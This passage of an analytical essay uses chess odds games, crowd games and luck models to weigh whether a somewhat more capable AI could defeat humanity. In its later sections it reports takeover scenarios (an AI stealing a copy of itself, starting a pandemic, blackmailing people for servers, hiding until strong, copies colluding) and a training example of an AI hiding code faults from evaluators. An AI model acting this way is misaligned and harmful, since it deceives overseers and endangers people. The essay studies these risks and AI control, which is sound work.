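On these numbers, three times as much thinking time is worth about as much to a top player as receiving a rook instead of a knight. Kaufman would add about 100 points to both classical break-even ratings if the players had 45 minutes each instead of 90. He would also add about 100 for Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that players can't rely on openings they know.

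Between an upgrade in November and late January 2025, the queen-odds bot won 338 one-minute games against players rated above 3000 on Lichess's bullet scale, drew 50 and lost 58. Kaufman put its bullet rating at about 3350, level with the top human on the site, but said the best players could outscore it if they had a second minute or one extra second per move. Blass doubted that such results reveal much about chess skill, since one-minute games also test how fast a player can move a mouse. He thought a grandmaster rated 2600 might do better than Carlsen.

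Whittington, a chess programmer since 1980, said that blitz and bullet prove nothing because people make "errors of blindness" at those speeds. He wanted games of at least half an hour. Kaufman replied that titled players won't play long games for small prizes, and that cheating becomes harder to detect as games get longer. He also argued that a strong grandmaster at 3'+1" plays about as well as a 2200-rated player at 30'+10". If so, blitz results do show how well Leela plays, but against a much weaker opponent than the grandmaster's title suggests.

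### The 2026 challenges

In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which it gave odds of a queen for a knight. Players needed a Lichess blitz rating above 2500, and they had to reveal their identity and finish the games within 16 hours.

The first version allowed three minutes with no extra time per move, or a rough equivalent. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so Kaufman raised the limit to three minutes plus one second per move. Titled players then played more than 400 games at the new speed. According to Leela Chess Zero, several grandmasters failed before Xiong won the prize with a total score of 20–14, despite a losing record on his first day. Xie came closest of the others with 25–32. Two more International Masters, Vincent Rothuis and Kacper Drozdowski, scored around 30%, and nobody else came close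 to that.

Leela performed at about 2580 on FIDE's blitz scale at 3'+1". Xiong's FIDE blitz rating is above 2700, so his win fits the formula, but some other players rated above 2580 lost. Skill at odds games may be partly separate from skill at ordinary chess. Xiong said that playing many bullet games against the queen-odds bot had helped him. His margin was also small enough that he and Leela could have been equal, and the rules let players try repeatedly.

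The bot had no network trained for this handicap, so it used one trained for rook odds. Even so, Kaufman estimated its general level at about 2800 on Lichess's blitz scale. A Leela Chess Zero estimate from early 2024 was 2250 for the same handicap on the rapid scale. The scales differ, and people play better in rapid games, but most of the difference must be real improvement.

A second challenge opened on 21 March 2026, with Leela starting without both knights. Each player had three minutes per game with no added time, and the prize would go to the first person with a positive score and at least ten wins. Kaufman considered this a slightly larger handicap and expected that only someone of Xiong's class could win. Drozdowski had just beaten the bot convincingly in test games at three minutes plus one second per move, and the extra second helped him. Nobody seems to have announced a winner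 since, or to have published a later match against a leading grandmaster.

### Weaker players and larger handicaps

The bots have played far more games against ordinary players than against grandmasters. Their total passed one million in December 2025, including almost 700,000 at queen odds. One regular opponent told Kaufman that he had won about 20% of some 1,400 games, many at very fast speeds. Kaufman, who was 78, generally lost to the queen-odds bot in blitz and beat it in rapid. Players can also improve with practice. A commenter with a Lichess blitz rating of about 2470 lost his first few games, played with five minutes each plus three seconds per move, but raised his overall score above 50% after about 70 games.

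Gillen's *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* graphs games played by a Leela bot that starts without two or more pieces. The fourteen handicaps range from two knights to a queen and both rooks, nearly half of Leela's points. For each handicap, the graphs show how often people at different Lichess ratings won in bullet, blitz and rapid. In Gillen's own games, Leela overcame its disadvantage more often than not, though his losses felt like the result of careless mistakes.

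A beginner can win at the largest handicaps. Someone who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess played Leela without its bishops and knights. After nine games and a stalemate, he won. He exchanged pieces until Leela had so few moves left that he could check each one for danger. He expected to lose if Leela started without a queen and a knight instead. That handicap is also worth 12 points, but it leaves Leela with two more pieces to set traps with.

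Converting the graphs into break-even ratings is risky, as Gillen warns. He tended to win a little more often than the data implied, and suggested that people who win consistently stop playing or move to a harder handicap, while those who lose keep trying. In an invented example, two players have the same rating, but one beats Leela 80% of the time and stops after 5 games, while the other wins 20% of the time and plays 45. The average of their win rates is 50%, but together they win only 13 of 50 games, or 26%. In the real data, one user played more than a thousand games at the largest handicap, enough to create a spike in the graph for players rated 1400 to 1499.

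Gillen also suggested that people copy Leela's speed and therefore play worse than they do against humans. A commenter added that he resigned more readily than usual because the games didn't affect his rating and he could always get a rematch. Both habits make Leela look stronger than it is. Undetected computer help would make it look weaker, though few people have much reason to cheat in an unrated game.

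Gillen fitted a curve to the results to estimate Leela's rating at each handicap, and guessed that the estimates were a couple of hundred points too high. They were least reliable at the smallest handicaps, where too few strong players had taken part and the curve extended beyond the data. There is some outside evidence of Leela's strength at two-knight odds. In July 2025, Kaufman wrote that the bot was crushing players rated around 2400 on Lichess at those odds. When the project began, its developers had expected a close game against such players with Leela missing only one knight.

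## Which features of chess do not carry over to real conflicts?

When Leela plays a grandmaster, both sides can see the whole board, neither can recruit an ally or build a new piece, and the engine has trained on a huge number of similar games. Real conflicts have none of these features. Chess results would give a lower bound on what a superior opponent could do in a real conflict only if every difference between the two helped the more capable side, and several don't. Some people argue for the lower bound because a chess engine can win without editing the position, bribing the other player or tampering with the clock. They conclude that an equally superior opponent in the outside world would do at least as well.

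### Rules, secrets and deals

Both chess players know every legal move, even if they misjudge some of them, but in computer security, attackers often use a flaw that the defender didn't know existed. Open-ended rules probably favor the more capable side, which is likely to be better at finding such options, especially in fields that people have explored little. But they also let the weaker side refuse to play, for example by switching off the other side's computers while it still can.

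It is less clear which side hidden information favours. A player can't calculate the moves of pieces it can't see, so secrecy makes calculation less valuable and knowledge of the enemy more valuable. The cleverer side doesn't always have more of that knowledge. People may be able to read an AI's records and run tests on copies of it, while the AI may have read most of what people have published about their own defences.

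Chess players have nothing to negotiate, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Real fighting destroys things both sides want, so both can gain from a settlement. This should help the weaker side, which can accept a small share instead of a small chance of winning everything. The terms will still reflect who would probably win, and a deal is worth little if the stronger side can break it later.

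Deception and persuasion probably favour the more capable side, as titotal thought, but people disagree about how much. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman doubted that superior intelligence helps much with manipulation, and pointed out how hard it is to talk a dog into giving up a bone. A commenter replied that a person is much better at this than another dog, because a person can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more. An AI could also offer people money or status to act on its behalf. But most people would more readily trust a side led by humans, which matters when both sides need allies.

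Growth is the difference from chess that could most help a skilled but outnumbered side. Chess players' forces shrink as the game goes on, except when a pawn is promoted, while real opponents raise money, build factories and invent weapons. Suppose one side starts with 1% of the other's resources and doubles its own every year, while the larger side grows by 3% a year. The smaller side would catch up in about seven years. Growth therefore favours a more capable side that can avoid a fight for long enough, and it gives the larger side a reason to act early.

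### Does planning far ahead still pay?

An engine can give up its queen because it has checked that every reply leads to a win many moves later. Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that AI systems will far outperform people today in many fields, but they doubt that this kind of planning would let such a system take over the world.

The main argument that long-range planning helps less in real conflicts than in chess is that the world is too noisy. Sophisticated weather models easily beat simple rules of thumb at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but their advantage shrinks for later days and eventually disappears. In Heninger's pinball example, measuring the ball's position 625 times more precisely lets you predict only four more bounces.

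Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to be most useful for what they call short-term work, such as a computer program, a bridge design or a scientific paper, which someone can judge on its own merits as soon as it is finished. Running a company or a country is long-term work, because nobody can be confident that a strategy is good until long after choosing it. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, and they cite the army test scores of Swedish men as evidence that they don't. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above average, higher than about 88% of men, while the heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 above average, higher than about 80%.

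Barak and Edelman also think chess misrepresents who would be fighting. A human who plays an engine plays alone, but people in a real conflict would have AI tools of their own. Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They think the second company would have little advantage. Its AI chief executive might propose the business equivalent of a queen sacrifice, which only an enormous tree of possible moves could justify, and the board would have to follow the plan blindly for years.

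Chess itself gives this idea mixed support. Barak and Edelman note that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and an engine consistently beat engines playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. But a person who follows a good engine's advice can still draw with almost anyone, as correspondence players do, and although that person adds no skill, they do decide which side the engine plays for.

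Critics on LessWrong challenged both parts of the argument. Noise limits everyone's foresight, but to win a conflict you may only need to see slightly further than your enemy. A general who can forecast the weather one day further ahead can choose a better day for the battle. Some trends also last for generations, such as the growth of economies and technology, so a plan to accumulate money and technology doesn't depend on predicting particular events. Barak answered that simple rules already capture the predictable part of the future, and that the rest is noise to everybody. His answer underrates the value of correcting a plan along the way. In Yudkowsky's airport example, the driver needs to respond well to the traffic but doesn't need to forecast it.

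Another reply is that, even if the essay is right about noise, a hostile AI would choose a plan made up of short tasks if those were where it had the biggest advantage. It might break into computers and copy itself onto them without ever needing a grand strategy.

The Swedish test scores are weak evidence. Companies also choose leaders for experience, charisma and connections, and each extra requirement lowers the average test score of the people who meet them all. We can also infer little about a mind far outside the human range from differences between people.

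The idea that people with AI tools could keep up depends on those tools doing what people want. One critic described how ordinary training might make them unreliable. Suppose developers reward a programming AI for how well its code seems to work in the first hour, and it learns to hide faults for an hour. They discover this weeks later and train it to stop. It may become honest, or it may learn to hide only faults nobody will ever find, which would mean planning far beyond its task. Another commenter thought companies would notice and fix the cause, because hidden faults would cost them money.

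By 2026, the essay's forecast about AI engineers looked right, and progress had been faster than its timeline of the "next few decades". At the start of the year, episode *47* of the podcast AXRP (2026) discussed a "50% time horizon" of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, meaning that the model succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long. Newer models have passed that figure, and the best now often finish software tasks that would take a person a day or more.

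This progress weakens one of the essay's supporting arguments. Barak and Edelman warned that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, would struggle with long tasks. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, 37% of attempts avoid one for 100 steps, but only about 1 in 23,000 does for 1,000 steps. They also noted that reinforcement learning had seen little success outside games and other simple settings. Developers now use it extensively, and AI systems have continued to manage longer and longer tasks.

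The forecast about AI chief executives remains untested. METR (2026), the organisation behind the time-horizon estimates, says its test tasks can differ from real work in several ways, including how messy they are, how clearly the goal is defined and how much background knowledge they need. It adds that developers can train a model on any task that a program can grade. Even a month of programming counts as short-term work in the essay's sense if tests can check the result. Longer time horizons therefore can't show whether an AI would outplan a well-advised government over ten years.

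### How chance reduces the value of skill

Chance can protect the weaker side even when nobody needs to plan far ahead. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, add luck to the Bradley–Terry model by supposing that a coin toss decides a fraction α of contests and skill decides the rest. If E is the stronger side's expected score from the rating formula, its chance of winning becomes

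P = α/2 + (1 − α) × E

However skilled the stronger side is, it can't win more than 1 − α/2 of the time.

| Rating gap | Skill decides every contest | Luck decides a fifth | Luck decides half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 61% | 57% |
| 400 | 91% | 83% | 70% |
| 800 | 99% | 89% | 75% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90% | 75% |

At an 800-point rating gap, the weaker side wins about one contest in a hundred if skill decides everything, but about one in nine if luck decides a fifth of them. In the second case, the weaker side will still win one contest in ten however much the stronger side improves.

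Jerdee and Newman fitted their model to results from games, sports and social hierarchies. They found little sign of this extra luck in games and sports, but in social hierarchies even a heavy underdog often had some chance. Rivals in the hierarchies were also much less evenly matched. One "level" is a skill gap at which the better player wins 73% of the time. A typical pair was 1.17 levels apart (about 200 rating points) in a sample of online chess games, and 6 levels apart (more than 1,000 points) among vervet monkeys. Upsets may therefore happen between real rivals who are far more unequal than people who choose to play each other at chess. None of these contests was a war, so they don't give a value of α for armed conflict.

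Poker shows how long it takes for luck to even out. Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015), in *Beyond Chance?*, analysed a year of online games with more than 600,000 players. They ranked the regular players by their results in the first six months, then randomly sampled hands that the best 1% and the worst 1% played in the next six months. The last column of this table converts the results into chess ratings.

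| Hands played | Best 1% ahead of worst 1% | Equivalent rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 21 |
| 100 | 57% | 49 |
| 1,000 | 71% | 156 |
| 10,000 | 96% | 552 |

The players' skill is the same in every row. The better player's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of hands played, while the typical swing from luck grows only with the square root of that number. Playing ten times as many hands therefore makes the lead about three times as large relative to luck.

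Potter van Loon and colleagues judge that skill outweighs chance in poker after about 1,500 hands, when the best 1% of players were ahead three times in four. When they compared the best and worst tenths of players instead, reaching that point took about 6,500 hands.

*Playing in the dark*, an essay about how to make AI go well, gives a much higher figure of roughly 100,000 hands. It holds that over fewer hands, luck outweighs a strong professional's edge over a competent player, which it puts at about 5% of the money wagered. The essay cites no data for the 100,000 figure, but it and the lower figure could both be right. A competent player is a much tougher opponent than one from the worst 1%, and by the square-root rule, an edge one eighth as large takes about 64 times as many hands to show.

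The essay's main point is that humanity goes through the arrival of powerful AI only once, which is like playing a single hand of cards. Whether a conflict resembles one hand or thousands depends on what happens after a failure. A side that can abandon a failed attempt with little loss and try again is playing many hands, so its skill will show eventually. If the first failed attempt exposes it and ends its chances, it gets only one hand, and luck matters a great deal.

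Luck helps whichever side would otherwise lose, and that could be the more skilled side if it has few resources. Leela, which starts its odds games with less material, complicates them for much the same reason.

### One champion against a crowd

People in a real conflict could also combine their efforts, which a lone chess player can't do. In 2025, Carlsen played a game of Chess960 on Chess.com against a crowd that voted on each move. According to LatestLY, each side had 24 hours per move, and the site had predicted that Carlsen would win by a wide margin. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the crowd instead forced a draw after 32 moves.

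Champions have played several such games. Paul reports some of the earlier results in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*.

| Year | Champion | Crowd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Anatoly Karpov | Online voters | Karpov won |
| 1999 | Garry Kasparov | More than 50,000 | Kasparov won in 62 moves |
| 2002 | Magnus Carlsen, aged 11 | Readers of a Norwegian news site | Draw in 31 moves |
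| 2014 | Magnus Carlsen | Norway | Carlsen won |
| 2024 | Viswanathan Anand | About 70,000 | Anand won |
| 2025 | Magnus Carlsen | More than 143,000 | Draw in 32 moves |

Excluding the game Carlsen played as a child, the crowds scored half a point from five games, or 10%, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 380 points. Against champions rated around 2800, that would put the crowds near 2400, the level of an International Master. Five games are far too few to estimate this reliably, but the crowds clearly played much better than most of their members could have alone. They may not have played better than their advisers. The 2025 crowd had five coaches, including a grandmaster and two International Masters.

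Voting removes mistakes that only a few people make, but not those that many people share. On the fifth move of the 2025 game, 35% of voters chose a move that would have lost a piece, and the move the crowd played beat it by only 700 votes. Turnout was also low. TarjeiJS counts 508,000 votes over the whole game, an average of about 16,000 per move, or one in nine of the people who signed up.

The 1999 game shows how much depends on organisation. Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, was one of four official advisers. She collected the crowd's suggestions and their refutations into one tree of analysis. Stronger players began sending her their ideas, and the voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Kasparov said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other.

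After 50 moves, the position was a draw with correct play. On move 54, the voters followed Krush's recommendation, which turned out to be the losing mistake. Four moves later, her advice arrived late because of an email problem, and the voters chose a weaker move in a position that was already lost.

The crowd also had trouble with secrecy and loyalty. Kasparov later admitted that he had read its public forum during the game. Near the end, some frustrated players campaigned for a deliberate blunder, which won the next vote. Microsoft, the host, cancelled that vote because some people had voted more than once.

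These games between a champion and a crowd measure the value of extra minds, since both sides had the same pieces. The crowd also had a day to discuss each move, which people might not have in a fast-moving conflict. An AI could form a crowd by running many copies of itself, and the copies might share information faster and trust one another more than people do. Extra minds help a side that can organise them, but it is much less certain that people would have more of them than the AI.

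### Practice and the lower-bound argument

Leela's odds networks had plenty of practice games, and the engine can try a line of play and then return to the same position. Nobody can practise a whole conflict between an AI and humanity this way. An AI could rehearse parts of one, such as breaking into computers, because it can repeat the attempt and check the result. It would have to guess much more about how governments would react when they found out.

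Lack of practice probably makes a real AI less effective than its general ability would suggest. It was probably part of the reason Stockfish lost to titotal at queen odds. People lack practice too, because they have plenty of experience fighting one another but none fighting an AI. If only one side has been able to rehearse, even a large gap in ability may not decide the result, as KataGo's losses to a much weaker program show.

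The lower-bound argument is right that a competent engine should do no worse if it is given extra options and nothing else changes, because it can ignore the ones that don't help. But moving from chess to a real conflict also gives the other side new options, adds luck and takes away the engine's practice. If a coin flip decided a fifth of contests, a side that would score 99% at chess would win 89% of the time. Chess results don't measure whether the freedom to break the rules would add more or less than those ten percentage points.

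## What follows for an AI that is only somewhat more capable than people?

Writers who accept the same chess results disagree about how such an AI would fare against people. Some expect it to win because it makes slightly better decisions. Others think it could easily lose, because people would start with far more resources. Another argument assumes that the AI is no more capable than people but has an enormous number of copies.

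### Is a small advantage enough?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with chess engines "repeatedly" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, according to Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. One of these comparisons is about what it means for an AI to want something, rather than who would win. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes a passage in which they describe Stockfish defending its pieces, laying traps and winning, and say they will call this "wanting" to win. They argue that training an AI to succeed also trains it to want things in this sense. Chess engines are a fair example, since they pursue a win relentlessly without needing feelings about it.

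Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity in such a conflict to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. They have in mind an AI smarter than all of humanity together, which might think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and use science that nobody yet understands. But Sable, the AI in their fictional story, starts with a smaller advantage. It relies on that advantage to steal a copy of itself, get access to biology laboratories and start a pandemic, and only then improves itself into a superintelligence.

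*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues directly that a small advantage in intelligence is enough to win, partly by definition. It defines intelligence as the ability to decide what happens despite opposition, so an AI more intelligent than all humans must get its way. Under that definition, you can find out which side is more intelligent only by seeing who wins, so the definition can't help you predict the winner.

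The essay also argues that a slight advantage is enough because small advantages grow exponentially. A toy calculation can test this by having two sides fight a series of rounds until one is too far ahead to catch. The winner of each round gains 100 rating points on the other side for the next one.

| Starting gap | Stronger side wins one round | Wins most of 25 separate rounds | Wins when each victory adds 100 points |
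|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 93% | 78% |
| 200 | 76% | 99.8% | 94% |

Compounding makes the stronger side more likely to win than it would be in a single round, but less likely than in a long series where every round starts afresh. This is because compounding favors whichever side gets ahead early, and when the gap is modest, the first few results depend heavily on luck. A side that starts 100 points ahead has an 18% chance of losing the first two rounds, which would leave it 100 points behind.

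The essay's condition is also stricter than the word "slightly" suggests. The machine must make decisions more consistently than "any combination of humans adversarial to it", which would include governments with their advisers and computers. An AI could outperform every individual by a wide margin and still not meet that standard.

### Can people rely on having more resources?

titotal's answer was that some shortage of resources will defeat any level of skill. Understanding AI makes a related argument. Chess players start with equal forces, so "even a small difference in intelligence can be decisive", whereas a rogue AI would start with far less than governments and large companies have. The claim about chess is too strong, since a 50-point gap gives the better player an expected score of only 57%. The claim about the rogue AI fits most of the scenarios that people discuss, and in odds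 games a shortage of material does cancel a great deal of skill.

The article's historical example is the Second World War, in which Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing made discoveries that helped the Allies win but didn't gain much political power. Building an atomic bomb required a government that could pay to enrich uranium, and the Allied leaders kept control of the war effort. This shows that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power. It is weaker evidence about an AI that wants power, because these scientists weren't trying to take over.

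One reader of titotal offered a counterexample from strategy games. At high difficulty levels, the computer player often gets extra resources, and good human players still beat it. Like Leela, these players have fewer resources but more skill. Having more resources is therefore not enough by itself to win, and the result depends on how large the advantage is.

Another reader objected to titotal's scenario in which people catch a rogue AI early, arguing that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence and that a hostile AI would not reveal itself when it was weakest. Chess has no equivalent, because neither player can hide that a game has started.

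Kraus thinks people could make it much harder for an AI to hide. Tighter security at AI companies would make it harder for a system like Sable to steal a copy of itself, and tighter security at laboratories would hinder attempts to start a pandemic. Cheap, fast language models could read an AI's memory, emails and other output for signs of malice. In chess terms, these measures remove some of the AI's pieces before the game starts. They should matter most when the gap in ability is modest, because a handicap large enough to defeat a slightly better player may make little difference to a far better one.

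Some researchers want to impose a handicap like this on purpose, an approach they call AI control. It means restricting an AI that people don't trust so that it can do useful work without escaping. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that odds chess could be a small-scale model of this. A controlled AI would know less about the safeguards than the people testing them, and could not simply try again after a failed escape.

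Gillen doesn't think Leela's results count for or against control, because he mostly agrees with supporters of control about how likely a near-human AI is to escape. He expects control to fail because people need a great deal of labour to tell good research from research that only looks good, and because they will keep training the AI to be cleverer when it fails to solve a problem, which would widen the capability gap.

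People could also get help from other AI systems. *Understanding AI* points out that you can have about an even chance against a chess engine if you run your own copy and play the moves it recommends. The relevant gap would then be between the best AI and "humans advised by the second-best AI". Since rival companies usually catch up within months, that gap might be modest even if the best AI were far ahead of unaided people.

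Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book's online supplement that people wouldn't know how to steer these other systems well enough to keep them on humanity's side, and that the AIs might cooperate with one another and leave people out. Kraus answers that steering them may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, and that it need not be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. We can't learn about loyalty from chess, because an engine will analyse a position for anyone who runs it.

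### What if AIs are no better than people but far more numerous?

Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely about the long-term effects of AI, argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity. He starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. He assumes that around 2036, someone will build the first AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can do remotely. On the estimates he uses, the computing power that trained it could run several hundred million copies for about a year.

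There would be more than 100 times as many copies of the AI as people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and the copies would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more efficiently, until there were billions of them. Karnofsky says the starting number would be larger if the AI arrived later, so it would presumably be smaller if the AI arrived earlier.

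People could switch off the servers, so Karnofsky expects the AIs to look for a safe base first. They might persuade, pay or blackmail people into renting property and servers for them, or take over a company's machines while appearing to do its normal work. Until then they would mostly behave well, much as people planning a revolution avoid small uprisings that are sure to fail.

This argument reverses the odds game by making the two sides about equal in skill and giving the AIs the extra material. Between two players of International Master strength, an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points, so the player who has it should score over 99%. If a large majority of the world's skilled workers were on one side, that side would plausibly have a similar advantage.

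But extra minds help a side differently from extra pieces. Cotra (2026) remarks in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that ten people working together produce less than ten times what one person would. In the games between champions and crowds, how much the extra minds helped depended on how they were organised. Copies of one AI might find organising easier than people do, but they would also share blind spots. Every copy of the same KataGo network was vulnerable to the ring attack, so a vote among a million copies would not have removed the weakness.

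Coordination matters even more than numbers here. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that all the AIs work together against people, and leaves the reasons for another time. If half the copies stayed loyal, people would also have hundreds of millions of skilled AI workers, and the AIs' advantage in numbers would disappear.

### The argument from chess, premise by premise

"Engines beat any human at chess" is a long way from "an AI would win a conflict with humanity". Getting from one to the other takes at least these premises:

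| | Premise | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best engines beat any human at chess on equal terms, although they make mistakes. | Ratings |
| 2 | When resources are equal, the better side usually wins, and the size of the gap determines how often. | Ratings, within chess |
| 3 | A side that is good enough can win with fewer resources. | Odds games |
| 4 | An AI will be better than people, helped by their own AI tools, at whatever decides a conflict. | Needs other evidence |
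| 5 | The AI will have goals that bring it into conflict with people. | Needs other evidence |
| 6 | Its advantage in ability will outweigh the resources people have when the conflict begins. | Odds games show that this can happen; whether it will needs other evidence |
| 7 | People will not be able to call off the contest or change its terms, for example by switching the AI off. | Needs other evidence |
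| | Therefore the AI would probably win. | |

Chess establishes the first three claims well enough, but a person can accept them and still doubt the conclusion. If each of the other four had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, all four would be true only 41% of the time. Karnofsky's argument replaces the claim that the AI is better with the claim that AIs are more numerous, so it needs evidence about numbers and coordination instead.

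It is hard to show that an AI is better than people at whatever decides a conflict. For example, Kraus says that Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. A proof would be strong evidence of mathematical ability, but much weaker evidence that Sable could outwit an intelligence agency or keep a secret for a year.

### Changing the gap and the handicap

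The table shows how much the conclusion depends on the balance between ability and resources in a hypothetical conflict that works like chess. It follows the simple handicap model, subtracting the value of the missing piece from the rating gap. The value of a knight depends on how good the odds-receiver is, so the table uses three of Kaufman's estimates.

| Skill of the human side | Value of a knight | 200-point gap, equal resources | 200-point gap, AI a knight down | 1,000-point gap, AI a knight down |
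|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual player (1100) | 300 | 76% | 36% | 98% |
| Club player (1800) | 600 | 76% | 9% | 91% |
| International Master (2400) | 1,000 | 76% | 1% | 50% |

The percentages are the AI's expected score. In the middle row, the AI starts as a clear favourite, becomes a heavy underdog when it loses the knight, and becomes a heavy favourite when its lead in skill grows to 1,000 points. A modest lead is easily lost, since even one missing pawn is worth about 200 points between masters and would cancel a 200-point lead.

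The rows differ because a skilled player wastes less of an advantage. It is hard to say which row would describe humanity. Governments and armies have long experience of using their resources against other people but none against an AI, and they may disagree about whether the conflict has begun. If they used their resources as poorly as a casual player uses an extra knight, an AI could win even if it started with much less.

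Nobody knows how much servers, armies or money are worth in chess pieces. An army might be worth a queen against an AI confined to one building and very little against an AI running secretly in fifty countries. The table therefore can't give a probability for any real conflict. It does show that either side could win when the AI is more capable and people have more resources.

### How long did engines stay only modestly better?

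A modest gap is less reassuring if it lasts only a few months. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman. That period runs from a program rated around 800 in 1957 to Rybka, rated 2902 in 2006, when the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. The 1957 rating is uncertain because AI Impacts could not find a transparent source for it.

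Progress through the upper part of the range was somewhat faster. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the best program for home computers was rated 1631 in 1984, and programs had passed the best humans by 2005. That is about 1,200 points in 21 years, or 58 a year. At that rate, the best program would have trailed the human champion by less than 400 points for about seven years.

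Engines then took about as long to get 400 points ahead of the best human. The top program's rating rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, an average of about 47 points a year. If the rise was steady, engines were only modestly better than the best human until about 2014. Ordinary grandmasters fell that far behind sooner, because a program rated 2902 was already 400 points ahead of a player rated 2500.

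People also improved, but by far less. The human record rose by only 31 points, to Carlsen's 2882, and AI Impacts thinks it would probably have been lower if top players had not been able to learn from engines.

The speed at which computers move through the range of human ability has varied greatly between fields. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that they took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman at Go, but only 3 years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at classifying images. The long period of near-equality in chess shows that such periods are possible, but it may not be typical.

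### How quickly did the odds bots improve?

Leela's odds bots improved much faster than engines did at ordinary chess. The table compares early estimates from Leela Chess Zero with later ones by Kaufman. All are Lichess ratings, and where an estimate specifies a colour, Leela plays White.

| Leela starts without | Early 2024 | Later estimate | Rise | Rise after adjusting for time control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
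| Knight | 3000 (blitz) | 3200 (blitz, March 2025) | 200 | 200 |
| Rook | 2650 (rapid) | 3050 (blitz, March 2025) | 400 | about 200 |
| Queen (human gives a knight) | 2250 (rapid) | 2800 (blitz, March 2026) | 550 | about 350 |
| Queen | 1800 (rapid) | 2550 (blitz, March 2025) | 750 | about 550 |

In early 2024 the knight-odds bot performed about 200 points better in blitz than in rapid, so the last column subtracts 200 wherever the two estimates are for different speeds. This adjustment is rough, but the improvement was clearly largest at the biggest handicap.

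Most of these gains came from getting better at playing against people with less material, and they would barely have shown up in a rating for ordinary chess. An AI could similarly become more effective in a conflict by learning to exploit human mistakes, while measures of its general ability stayed nearly flat.

Kaufman wrote for Leela Chess Zero in December 2025 that he expected the odds bots to keep improving much faster than is possible in standard chess. The network for rook odds had not improved for a year, but changes to the search had brought rapid progress. Gillen suspected there was room for a moderate but not huge improvement. One possible improvement was to predict a particular opponent's mistakes from their past games, instead of relying on a model of people in general.

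### How fast is AI progress now?

For AI in general, the best recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck to a further speed-up over the next year.

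The size of the acceleration is less certain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusion.

Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves:

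1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better software. If only the software part speeds up, it has to more than double to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that range, or four to nine times.
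3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the new pace takes still more help. Cotra's rough figure for today is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. If better AI speeds up researchers, and this helps them build better AI, the process could be self-reinforcing. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) also thinks AI that fully drives its own improvement may be less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

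METR's measure is not a chess rating, so we can't use it to work out how many points ahead of people an AI is or will be. Success at well-defined tasks also may not carry over to a conflict. But as an illustration of how pace matters, a lead growing at 47 points a year, the rate at which engines improved after 2006, takes about eight and a half years to go from zero to 400 points. At twice that rate it takes a little over four years, and if the rate starts at 47 and doubles every year, it takes about three.

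Yudkowsky and Soares expect a more abrupt change. In their supplement, they argue that an AI weak enough to test safely operates "under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone, so methods that work on the first may fail on the second. Kraus objects that they don't make clear why the change should be so sharp. If progress is gradual, people can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, though faster progress would leave them less time.

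A faster pace would also weaken the protection that people get from the second-best AI. If a rival company is always six months behind, its AI trails the leader by 25 points when the leader gains 50 a year, but by 200 points when the leader gains 400.
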